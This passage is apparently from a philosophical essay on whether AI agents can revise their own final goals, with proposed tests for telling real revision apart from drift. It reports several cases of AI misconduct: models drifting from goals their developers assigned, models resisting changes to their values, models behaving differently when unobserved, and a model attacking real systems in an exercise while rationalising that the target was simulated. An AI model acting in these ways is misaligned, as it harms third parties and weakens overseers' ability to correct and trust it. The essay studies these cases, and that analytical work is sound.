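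For the principle to be a real requirement, ends must have some authority over the person who has them. Korsgaard (2008), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, locates this authority in the agent's autonomy, her capacity to govern herself. She concludes that nothing can require us to take the means to our ends unless reason also requires us to have certain ends. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, describes a similar thought, that people are not really required to take the means to something they merely happen to desire.

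On this account, agents revise goals using the same capacity with which they pursue them. Korsgaard rejects the idea that deliberation uncovers what we "really" wanted all along. A heroin addict does want heroin, and when he deliberates he is working out what he ought to want. If that is right, we can reject Häggström's claim that an AI that gave up making paperclips for a worthier goal must have wanted that goal from the start.

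The argument implies that if a developer installed the goal of making paperclips, and the system had no authority over that goal, then failing to buy wire would violate no requirement of reason. But someone can accept that reason requires us to take the means or give up the end without accepting that it requires any particular end. In any case, an observer applying the instrumental test only has to judge whether a system's behaviour suits its goals, and can do so without knowing why anybody *ought* to take suitable means. Korsgaard's account also treats the principles of reason as fixed, since no agent can revise the principles that make revision possible.

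### Aspiring to values one does not yet have

The philosopher Agnes Callard starts from people who want to care about something they don't yet care about. Her example, in an interview excerpted in Leiter Reports' *Economist Tyler Cowen (George Mason) talks to philosopher Agnes Callard (Chicago)* (2018), is someone who wants to appreciate a certain kind of music more than she does. Suppose a student signs up for a course on classical music. She has glimpsed what other people hear in it, but listening mostly bores her. Given her present desires, another psychology course would be a better choice.

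Callard says that the student acts on a *proleptic* reason, which has two parts. One is something that appeals to her now, such as a teacher she admires. The other is the value of the music, which she will grasp fully only if she succeeds. She knows that her present reason is not quite the right one, but she can still be rational.

Callard replies to a version of the Humean challenge. On this view, a new value either follows from the agent's old ones, so it isn't really new, or doesn't, so the agent acquired it by accident. Callard thinks this leaves out the student in a music course, whose partial grasp of the music's value guides her towards a fuller one. She works at the course each week because of what she already sees in the music, and that work changes what she sees in it.

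It is less clear that we need a special type of reason to describe the student. She already wants to become someone who enjoys classical music, and taking the course is an ordinary means to that. Her desire might be vague, but vague desires are common. Callard's view of the values themselves is more distinctive. She holds that nobody can aspire to be a gangster, because people can only aspire to something good. We could then say that the assistant that gave up commission had improved, and that one that made the opposite switch had not, but only if some values are better than others regardless of what anyone wants.

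### Decision-theoretic models of changing values

A decision theorist might hope to describe all this without a new theory of reasons, by giving the agent more complicated utilities. The simplest addition is a preference about one's own preferences. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes Giang, who values seriousness in everything and thinks joking with friends is a waste of time. But he would like to value frivolity a little more, as his friend Gail does, and he expects that spending time with her would help him do so. If his present utilities include this wish, he has an ordinary instrumental reason to see more of Gail.

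This is partly right, since people are often dissatisfied with what they want. But the wish to be less serious is then the fixed standard for judging other desires. Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, imagines a machine with the same structure. It makes paperclips until it judges that the world has enough, then picks a new product, because a higher goal of serving humanity controls the lower one. Adding more levels would still leave the highest goal fixed.

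#### Uncertainty about what matters

Another approach lets the agent be unsure of its own values. Suppose an agent is 60 per cent confident that punctuality matters most on a certain trip and 40 per cent confident that low emissions do. It gives each option a utility under each value and weights the results by its confidence:

| Option | If punctuality matters most | If low emissions matter most | Expected utility at 60/40 | Expected utility at 33/67 |
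|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Train | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.62 | 0.70 |

At first the agent takes the flight. Then, looking back on earlier trips, it finds that it regrets the emissions more than the late arrivals. It thinks that such regret has a probability of 0.6 if low emissions matter most and 0.2 if punctuality does. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, gives its new confidence in punctuality:

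(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.6) = 0.12 / 0.36 = 1/3

The agent's confidence in low emissions rises to two thirds, and it now prefers the train. This looks much more like revision for a reason than Giang's case does, because the agent responds to evidence about what is worth pursuing.

However, learning can only move weight between values already on the list. If the programmer never considered that seeing the countryside might matter, that value starts with a probability of zero, and no evidence can raise it because zero multiplied by anything is zero. The figures of 0.6 and 0.2, which determine what counts as evidence about values, are also fixed. An agent that interpreted its regrets differently would reach a different conclusion from the same experience.

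The agent also needs a common scale for the two values. If we double both utilities in the low-emissions column, the agent's preferences under that value stay the same, but the train now scores higher, 0.94 to 0.78, before the agent has learned anything. A Humean can also say that the agent always had one final goal, to do whatever matters most.

#### Utilities for future selves

Pettigrew's own proposal is for people who expect their values to change. In his example, Aneri must choose between working as a conservation officer and joining the police. She would now find police work frustrating, because it leaves little room for self-direction. But she knows that people tend to take on the values of their jobs, and as a police officer she would come to value conformity more. The job would then suit her slightly better than conservation suits her now.

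Pettigrew suggests that someone whose values may change think of herself as a collective of past, present and future selves, and choose by combining her current beliefs with a weighted average of those selves' utilities. Suppose that Aneri now rates conservation work at 10 and police work at 4, that she would rate police work at 11 once she was used to it, and that conservation work would not change her values. If her present and future selves count equally, conservation work scores 10 and police work scores (4 + 11) / 2 = 7.5. Police work scores higher only if she gives her future self more than six sevenths of the weight.

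Going by future values alone doesn't always give an answer, though it would be simpler for Aneri. Cheragh, another of Pettigrew's examples, is thinking of writing a novel. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise so much that she will wish she hadn't, but if she doesn't, her standards will stay as they are and she will wish she had.

One might also object that Aneri's present utilities already include whatever consideration she gives her future self. Pettigrew accepts that this would be right if utilities only summarized a person's preferences. But he thinks utilities are real attitudes that explain those preferences, so what Aneri values now is a separate question from how much her other selves should count.

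His model allows for decisions that are partly about who to become. It keeps fixed the selves' weights and the scale for comparing their utilities. It also explains little about why the values change. If a cult recruited Aneri and she came to value obedience, the model could give her new self the same weight as one that had reflected carefully, unless she had a separate reason to give it less.

#### One standard or many

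Each model leaves something fixed, so an agent needs some standard for each revision. A Humean can't conclude from this that a single standard survives every revision. A traveller may come to care less about punctuality because she cares about the people she rushes past. Years later, she may change how she treats those people because she has come to care more about honesty. Harry Frankfurt, as Schmidtz reports, argues that a person can't ask what to care about unless he already cares about some things. Frankfurt adds that these need not be fixed forever.

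By contrast, the programmer of a machine built on one of these models usually writes down, once and for all, its list of values and the rule for updating them.

### Totschnig's case for a fully autonomous AI

Engineers call a system autonomous if it can work without human guidance. Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, reserves "full autonomy" for an agent that chooses its own goal. He argues that such an AI is possible in principle, against the usual view that a rational agent would never change its final goal. He thinks that view wrongly assumes that what an agent wants is separate from how it understands the world.

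An agent's understanding determines what its goal means. If an AI turned all the paper in the universe, and everyone who might use it, into paperclips, it is unclear whether the objects would still count as paperclips, since there would be nothing left to clip. An AI that decided they didn't would have stopped much earlier. Technical definitions don't remove the problem, because they depend on scientific theories that may turn out to be wrong. The definition of a metre, for example, involves light, a vacuum and the second. A machine told centuries ago to collect phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things released, would now have to abandon the goal or guess what its makers would have wanted had they known better.

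This is specification again, and it works even for an agent with a single goal. But it doesn't show that the agent would reinterpret its goal in a sensible direction, or that the change would be large. Totschnig therefore adds an argument about validity. A general intelligence would understand what goals are, and so would know that a goal has force only if some value or principle supports it. It would regard a goal without such support as moot, and would adopt only goals that its own values justified. Totschnig considers four possible sources of those values (the objective world, reason itself, the agent's evolution and its own will) and expects the AI to change its original goal in every case.

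The argument moves too quickly from understanding to motivation. As Häggström argued about moral beliefs, an AI could accept the point and still not care. In 2020, Totschnig contrasted general intelligence with systems like self-driving cars, whose knowledge is limited to road traffic. Language models can now discuss the justification of goals at length, which makes the gap between understanding and motivation easier to see. An AI travel assistant could write a good essay on why commission isn't worth pursuing and then keep pursuing it.

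Dennis, a computer scientist, criticises both sides. She points out that no agent has a perfect model of the world, so even one that would never knowingly change its utility function might change it by mistake. Many systems also use rules other than maximising expected utility, such as taking any action that is good enough, and these might lead them to change their goals deliberately. This is a good reply to anyone who says that a rational AI's goal *cannot* change, although changing a goal by mistake is not the same as revising it.

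She objects to Totschnig's view on the grounds that a system may count as fully autonomous even if its utility function never changes. The machine that stops making paperclips when the world has enough of them would look autonomous to most people, although its goal of serving humanity is fixed. She also notes that if people can impose values on an AI, rather than letting it find its own, they might build one that is both fully autonomous and friendly. Totschnig is less hopeful. By his reasoning, we needn't fear a paperclip maximiser, but we also can't expect to control a general AI by giving it a good goal.

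### Building machines that respond to reasons

In *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, Wright and Sparks (2023) want engineers to aim to build AI systems that can revise their goals. They start from a proposal by Stuart Russell, who thinks it dangerous to give machines fixed objectives because people often specify them badly, as King Midas did. Russell would have machines pursue human objectives while remaining uncertain what those are. Such a machine has a reason to ask before it acts and to let people switch it off.

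Russell's machine resembles the agent that was unsure about punctuality and emissions, except that it is unsure about what people want. Wright and Sparks regard this as progress but object that people sometimes want pointless or bad things. They think a machine should be able to judge for itself which ends are good by responding to the reasons for and against adopting them. It would then have a better reason to be uncertain about ends than the one Russell gives, since anyone who reflects on what is worth doing has grounds for doubt. They do not claim that machines could be free in Kant's sense.

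Wright and Sparks also say that a machine which fails to do what there is good reason to do isn't really intelligent, however skilful it is. This seems mistaken, or at least an unhelpful use of the word, because a brilliant fraudster is still intelligent. The proposal also has a practical drawback. A machine that judges ends for itself may conclude that the people who disagree with it are wrong, and that being switched off would prevent something good, whereas a machine that only learns what people want will defer to them. Wright and Sparks offer a direction for research rather than a design, so a designer would still have to decide what the machine should treat as a reason. That decision looks much like choosing the list of values and the updating rule in the example above.

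### Agents that never revise a final goal

Some philosophers think that agency requires authority over one's own goals. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) argue that current AI systems lack genuine agency, in part because they work within the rigid limits of objectives that people programmed into them.

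Animals are the main difficulty for the view that a system isn't an agent if its goal comes from outside and it can't revise that goal. A scrub jay hides food, comes back for it later, and changes its methods when conditions change. As far as anyone knows, it never asks whether eating is worthwhile. Evolution gave it that goal, just as a developer gives a travel assistant its goal. On this view, then, the jay isn't an agent. Someone could reply that the jay's goal is its own because its survival depends on eating. That may be an important difference between animals and software, but it is not a difference in their ability to revise their goals.

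People also have final goals that they never chose and never revise. Schmidtz mentions survival and the wish to be good at what we do, and says there is nothing wrong with being simply gripped by an end. A farmer who took over his parents' land at sixteen and has never wondered whether to do anything else still acts for reasons. One might reply that only the ability to reconsider matters, and that the farmer has it even though he has never used it. By that standard, the farmer would count as an agent, but the jay would not, because it can't reconsider its goals.

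Philosophers may be drawn to the stricter view because they tend to start from an ideal. In *Bounded Agency*, Millgram (2019) observes that recent philosophers mostly try to describe something that is always and completely an agent, and treat everyday agency as a defective version of it. If we start instead with the jay, the farmer and an assistant that can find its user another route to Lisbon, revising final goals looks like a further ability that some agents have. Sebo calls agents with this ability rational agents, and Totschnig calls them fully autonomous.

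## Judging whether a deployed system has revised its goals

Suppose a travel assistant mostly books flights because they usually suit its user best. One Tuesday, while comparing hotels, it reads a long article about aviation and the climate. For the rest of the week it books only trains. When the user asks why, it replies that flying does too much harm.

The assistant may have revised a final goal for a reason, but an assistant whose only final goal was still to serve its user could make the same bookings, and so could one that had lost track of its instructions. Its reply doesn't settle the matter, because any model that has just read about emissions can easily write a sentence about them.

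### Seven explanations for the same bookings

| Explanation | How it might have come about | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| A new belief about what the user wants | The article reminded the assistant that she gives to environmental charities | It books flights again once she says that emissions don't matter to her |
| A new instrumental goal | It learned that her employer cuts travel budgets that exceed a carbon limit | It books flights again once the employer drops the limit |
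| An instruction in the text | A line in the article told AI systems not to book flights | The change disappears when the observer deletes that line and keeps the rest |
| Retraining | The developer released a new version that day | The new version books trains without the article, and the old version books flights despite it |
| Goal drift | The session grew long and the assistant began to copy its own recent behaviour | The change sets in gradually, even if the article is about cookery |
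| Inconsistency | The assistant was always liable to book either | Monday's copy already books a mixture of flights and trains for the same trip |
| Revision for reasons | The article convinced it that emissions matter in themselves | The change survives the user's indifference, extends to unlike tasks and reverses when the stated reason proves false |

These checks are much easier with software than with a person. An observer can restore the assistant as it was on Monday and rerun the week with a different article, preferably in an isolated copy that can't spend real money.

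Suppose an assistant that had been booking flights read an article on Tuesday and switched to trains. An observer can check whether the switch lasts by starting a new session, but the result is easy to misread. Most deployed models don't learn from each conversation, so the article can affect a later session only through the assistant's saved memory. If the assistant goes back to flights, retraining probably didn't cause the switch, but the assistant may still have revised its goal on Tuesday and lost the revision when the conversation ended. If it keeps booking trains, the observer should delete its saved notes one at a time. If deleting a note that the user prefers trains makes it return to flights, it was probably acting on a belief about her. A retrained model would keep booking trains even with no notes.

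A concern about emissions should also affect how the assistant sends a parcel, picks a hotel or decides whether to suggest a video call, whereas an instruction never to book flights would not. But a belief that the user cares about the climate would affect those tasks too, so the observer has to run this check with a user who has clearly said she doesn't care.

The best evidence that the assistant has a new final goal is that it keeps avoiding flights when its user wants them, but most developers would treat that as a fault. A milder test is for the user to say that either a plane or a train ticket will do. An assistant that only served her would book the cheaper ticket or the one listed first, while one that had a final goal of reducing emissions would still book the train.

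An inconsistent system needs a different remedy from one with an unwanted goal. Shea (2026) argues in *Representation and Agency* that engineers will have to deliberately design or train AI agents to have consistency and unity of purpose. Until they do, an observer should run Monday's copy of a system perhaps twenty times, to see how much its behavior varies, before concluding that anything changed on Tuesday.

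### Measuring the new concern

An observer can also estimate how much emissions matter to the assistant. On the usual Lisbon trip, the flight has an expected utility of 0.82 and the train 0.76. Suppose the flight produces 1 unit of emissions and the train 0.2, and let w be the weight the assistant gives to each unit. The flight then scores 0.82 − w and the train 0.76 − 0.2w, so the train wins whenever w is above 0.06 / 0.8 = 0.075. A very small concern is enough to change this booking, and trips where the flight has a bigger advantage are more informative:

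| Trip | Flight, ignoring emissions | Train, ignoring emissions | Choice if w = 0.2 | Choice under a ban on flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual trip | 0.82 | 0.76 | Train | Train |
| Much slower train | 0.95 | 0.50 | Flight | Train |
| Train that emits as much as the flight | 0.82 | 0.76 | Flight | Train |

An assistant that books the train every time is probably following a rule, which it may have picked up from a line in the article. An assistant that weighs emissions against the user's other interests should return to booking flights for the last two trips.

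A weight of 0.2 on emissions after the article is evidence of revision only if the weight was lower before. To find out, the observer can give Monday's copy the emissions figures in a plain table, with no argument attached. If it books the train, it already cared about emissions and the article only supplied a fact. This test lets an observer check Häggström's suspicion that an agent which seems to change its goal had the other goal all along.

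Correcting the figures for a train tests only whether the assistant takes suitable means to lower emissions. To find out whether it adopted that goal for a reason, the observer has to change the reasons it is given for lowering emissions. The observer could write two articles of the same length and tone, one with good evidence that emissions harm people and one whose evidence is irrelevant to its conclusion. An assistant that responds equally to both is probably responding to the topic rather than the argument. The observer could also later tell the assistant that the evidence of harm was fabricated and see whether it stops trying to lower emissions. People sometimes fail such tests too, so a single failure shouldn't count for much.

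### Experiments on goal drift

Researchers have studied goal drift more directly than any other explanation in the table. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four language models manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, which contains a developer's standing instructions, set a goal such as minimising the portfolio's carbon emissions. Later messages, through news of successful rivals and emails from unhappy investors, put pressure on the models to pursue a competing goal, such as profit, but none contained an instruction to switch.

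The team compared the share of its budget that a model invested in line with its goal with and without this pressure. If the share fell from 80 to 60 per cent, the drift score was 0.2. When the prompt only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for low emissions. Drift fell significantly in every case when the team told the models to pursue only the assigned goal and ignore the other one.

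Some of this might have been revision for reasons, since the investors' emails gave reasons. For instance, emails that presented a change of strategy as helpful to pension funds worked better than blunt demands. But developers train models to be helpful, so an appeal to helpfulness could also work by changing how a model interpreted the purpose of its instructions.

Another experiment tested whether an instrumental goal can turn into a final one. The models were prompted to pursue profit temporarily, as a means to lower emissions later, and to switch to lowering emissions once the fund reached a certain size. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, though in the hardest conditions it sometimes failed to sell old ones. Across the models, drift was larger through inaction than through action. An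 observer of the travel assistant should therefore also check whether it cancels flights it has already booked, since a system can apply a new goal to new decisions without reversing earlier ones.

To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Most of the drift disappeared, so length alone doesn't explain it. When they replaced only the model's own earlier responses with random strings, drift grew with the number of strings. Gibberish gives no reason to prefer profit, so this suggests that models copy patterns in their recent history. But the evidence is weak, because most of the relevant correlations were not statistically significant and a model that copied gibberish would also score as drifting if it merely stopped trading.

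Newer models drift much less in the original experiment. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer ones have since replaced, on managing the fund. Apart from GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, the models showed almost no drift over 30 rounds of pressure. But when models took over a fund that GPT-4o mini had already steered away from its goal, Qwen3-235B and standard Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift. GPT-5.1 was the only model that resisted consistently across the experiments.

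A travel assistant could inherit a preference for trains in the same way, from another assistant's booking history. Its user would see a sudden change with no new argument for it. The observer can test for this by keeping the article but replacing the history.

Some apparent drift came from unclear instructions. With a weaker prompt, GPT-5-mini often failed to follow the assigned goal completely. It followed the goal consistently once the prompt specified that it had to use the whole budget, including money already invested in shares. Its earlier behaviour may have reflected a different belief about what the developer wanted, which is a good reason to clarify an assistant's instructions before concluding that it has a new goal.

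Menon and colleagues also changed the goal themselves, editing the system prompt to make low emissions the goal after the models had pursued profit for 15 rounds. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the GPT and Gemini models switched at once. The version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before answering also switched. The two models that kept pursuing profit may not have detected the edit, so their behavior doesn't show that they were holding on to the old goal.

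In a further test, the system prompt set profit as the goal, and the user message that followed told the model to minimise emissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run, whereas the Gemini models usually followed the user. Someone who saw only the Gemini models' trades might have thought that the models had come to care about the climate, when they were following an instruction. Because the user message was a direct order, the result doesn't show how often models obey instructions hidden in articles.

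These results partly depend on the task. In a simulated emergency department, models had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while messages and patient deaths pushed them to prioritize by medical need. Most did well at returning to the assigned goal after taking over from a model that had drifted from it, perhaps because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a fund. An assistant that keeps to its goal when booking trips may still drift from it in a more complicated job.

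### Trained values under pressure

The goals in these experiments came from prompts. Training can also give a model values, which are harder to study because researchers can't remove them by deleting a line of instructions. Arike and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Greenblatt and others showing that language models sometimes try to prevent changes to their values even when no prompt tells them to. The argument for keeping a final goal predicts this behaviour, but the behaviour doesn't show that a model used that argument to decide what to do.

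The investment experiments provide some indirect evidence. Models drifted further from profit towards low emissions than from low emissions towards profit, which might mean that training had given them some concern for the environment. But the messages pressing for each goal also differed, so Arike and colleagues are right to be cautious about this. In the emergency department, most models put insured patients first despite the deaths. If training had taught them to care about medical need, a developer's instruction overrode that value, at least in a simulation.

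A trained value can therefore confuse the diagnosis of the travel assistant in two ways. The article might have brought to mind a concern for the climate that the model already had, in which case its goals did not change on Tuesday. Or an assistant that wanted to keep its new concern might book flights only while it expected someone to check. To detect the second case, the observer should include some trips where the assistant has no reason to think anyone is looking.

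### Persisting with a task against the evidence

In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which its Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 had to find a hidden piece of information belonging to a fictional company. It reached the real internet early on, and for most of a very long run it described what it found there as a simulation.

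The evidence against this premise was strong. The researchers showed each piece of evidence separately to other copies of the model, which judged 79 per cent of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly reached that conclusion in about 1 per cent of its steps.

The researchers also edited the evidence at earlier points in the record and let the model continue from there. At one of these points, stronger evidence that the target was real raised the share of runs in which the model said it might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent. The model still acted outside the exercise in about 45 per cent of runs, the same as before. Only a plain statement that the system was live on the public internet made the model abandon its original route every time, and it still looked for a simulated alternative in 22 per cent of those runs.

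None of this suggests a new final goal. The model tried to get the hidden information throughout, and Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task. But "poor judgement about means" is too mild a description. Suppose an agent values finishing the exercise at 1 and attacking a real company at −40. If it thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the target is real, the expected harm is 0.05 × 40 = 2, which outweighs the value of finishing, so it should stop. At 1 per cent the expected harm is 0.4, so it could go on.

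In one follow-up exchange, Claude Mythos 5 put the chance at 5 per cent. When the questioner asked why it was proceeding, it lowered its estimate to between 1 and 2 per cent, though it had received no new evidence. An instrumentally rational agent chooses its actions based on its beliefs, but the model seems to have changed its belief to fit what it was already doing. It may also have cared too little about harming outsiders, though nothing suggests that it acquired this fault during the exercise. Anthropic calls the two problems biased reasoning and recklessness, and had previously seen milder forms of both in its models.

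A similar incident involving Claude Opus 4.7 has a different explanation. The model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so a false belief about permission explains much of its behaviour, although it was reckless not to check.

Corrections can also wear off. When Claude Mythos 5 had just received a reminder to stay within the exercise, it stopped 90 per cent of the time. When three of its own turns came between the reminder and the decision, it stopped only 40 per cent of the time. This resembles the copying of recent behaviour that Arike and colleagues suspected, though here the model drifted from a limit on its means while keeping its goal. An observer who tells the travel assistant that its article was wrong should therefore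 watch several bookings, because the effect of the correction may fade after the first.

Anthropic's experiments have a weakness too, because in the longer reruns another model made up the outside world's responses. But they did correct the company's conclusion in July that Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. Anthropic now accepts that it relied too heavily on what the model wrote. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13 per cent of its answers to ordinary follow-up questions, and in 27 per cent when the questioner said the answer was private. But Arike and colleagues found that models' statements about their goals matched their behaviour fairly well. GPT-4o mini drifted most and usually named the wrong goal, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named the wrong one. The travel assistant's remark that flying does too much harm is therefore worth recording,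 but its bookings should count for more.

### Whose goals they are

Even if the travel assistant passed every check and really had come to care about emissions for good reasons, some philosophers would deny that the goal was its own. At the symposium that Facal reports on, Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre argued that agency in the philosophical sense means pursuing one's own ends, whereas AI systems pursue ends that people assign to them.

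In *Do AI agents have minds?* (Information Age, 2026), the philosopher Tom Cochrane argues that a program is an agent only if its goals don't depend on human goals. AI systems can come up with complex and unexpected sub-goals, but he thinks these mean nothing apart from the aims that people set. He compares them to a footballer's sub-goal of running past a defender, which is pointless unless the player is trying to score. In his view, real agents have goals because they care about things, and living beings can generate goals because their minds arise from keeping their bodies alive.

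The football example shows that a sub-goal depends on a larger goal, but it doesn't show that the larger goal must come from the player. A child whose parents made her join the team still runs past defenders in order to score. Cochrane's stronger point is that the child cares whether she scores, while the assistant may not care about anything, but the instrumental test doesn't require a system to care.

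In *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, a summary of his new article in *Mind & Language*, Shea (2026) accepts that AI agents have purposes, unlike rocks and glaciers. But he argues that something outside the system has imposed these purposes, while living things have purposes of their own. He thinks this is true even when an AI system pursues a goal that its makers didn't want. So a travel assistant that refused to book flights when everyone wanted it to would not have acquired a purpose of its own just by disobeying.

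If Shea is right, whether a system can revise a goal is a separate question from whether the goal is its own. A scrub jay never reconsiders whether to eat, yet finding food is its own purpose. An AI assistant might reconsider its goals carefully even though all of them were imposed on it. Shea does not think a system must be biological to have its own purposes, and he sees tiny hints that AI could develop them. He also thinks people can choose instead to build AI systems as ever more powerful tools.

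In *Critique of Agent Model*, Xing, Deng and Hou (2026) judge a system's agency by where its abilities are located. They call a system "agentic" if its competence comes from workflows engineers built around it, and "agentive" if its goals, identity, decision-making, self-regulation and learning arise within the system. Only agentive systems have genuine agency in their sense. They propose a design for an agentive system that would break its goals into smaller ones, simulate the results of its actions and direct its own learning, under human oversight. According to Downes, who quotes the paper, such an agent would keep updating its own parameters from experience in use.

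By this standard, a travel assistant whose concern for the climate was stored in a note would be agentic, while one whose experience had changed the model itself would be closer to agentive. The difference matters to a developer because a note is far easier to delete than a learned habit. It matters less for deciding whether the assistant revised its goal for a reason, since a model could absorb a goal into its parameters by accident, and a person who keeps her resolutions in a diary may have excellent reasons for them.

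Haidemariam (2026), in *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning*, argues that agentic AI can already represent, evaluate and revise its own goals. Haidemariam calls this "synthetic teleology" and holds that it does not require consciousness. The system keeps comparing its situation with its goals and adjusts both its actions and the goals as it works. Haidemariam proposes ways to measure this capacity, including how well a system recovers its purpose after a disturbance.

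Much of the evidence is about systems that criticise their own output, rewrite their plans and divide tasks into smaller ones. An assistant can do all of this without changing its final goal, as when it replaces a cancelled flight with a connection through Madrid. Haidemariam also says that some systems adjust their criteria of success, which would be more significant. But an assistant that accepted an arrival at one o'clock instead of noon might only have concluded that its user would accept the later time. To establish that a system has revised its final goal, researchers would have to show that the new criterion doesn't serve an older goal, and drift experiments don't show this.

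Jeff Sebo warned the same symposium against holding AI to stricter standards than people, who are also products of biology, upbringing and other outside influences. This is a strong reply to the claim that a goal can't belong to a system because it came from somewhere else. A woman who gives up flying after reading an article got her concern from the article, and her willingness to listen from her parents and teachers. People would still accept that she changed her mind for a reason, without needing to return her to an earlier state and rerun her week.

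People do have better grounds for trusting her explanation, because they have long experience of how humans respond to arguments and much less experience of language models. So it is fair to demand more tests of the assistant, but not to demand that its goals have no outside source. Shea's position can survive this objection if living things differ from machines in how their purposes arise, and not merely in having purposes nobody gave them. Cossette-Lefebvre's position is harder to defend, because hardly anyone would have ends of their own if outside influence were enough to disqualify them.
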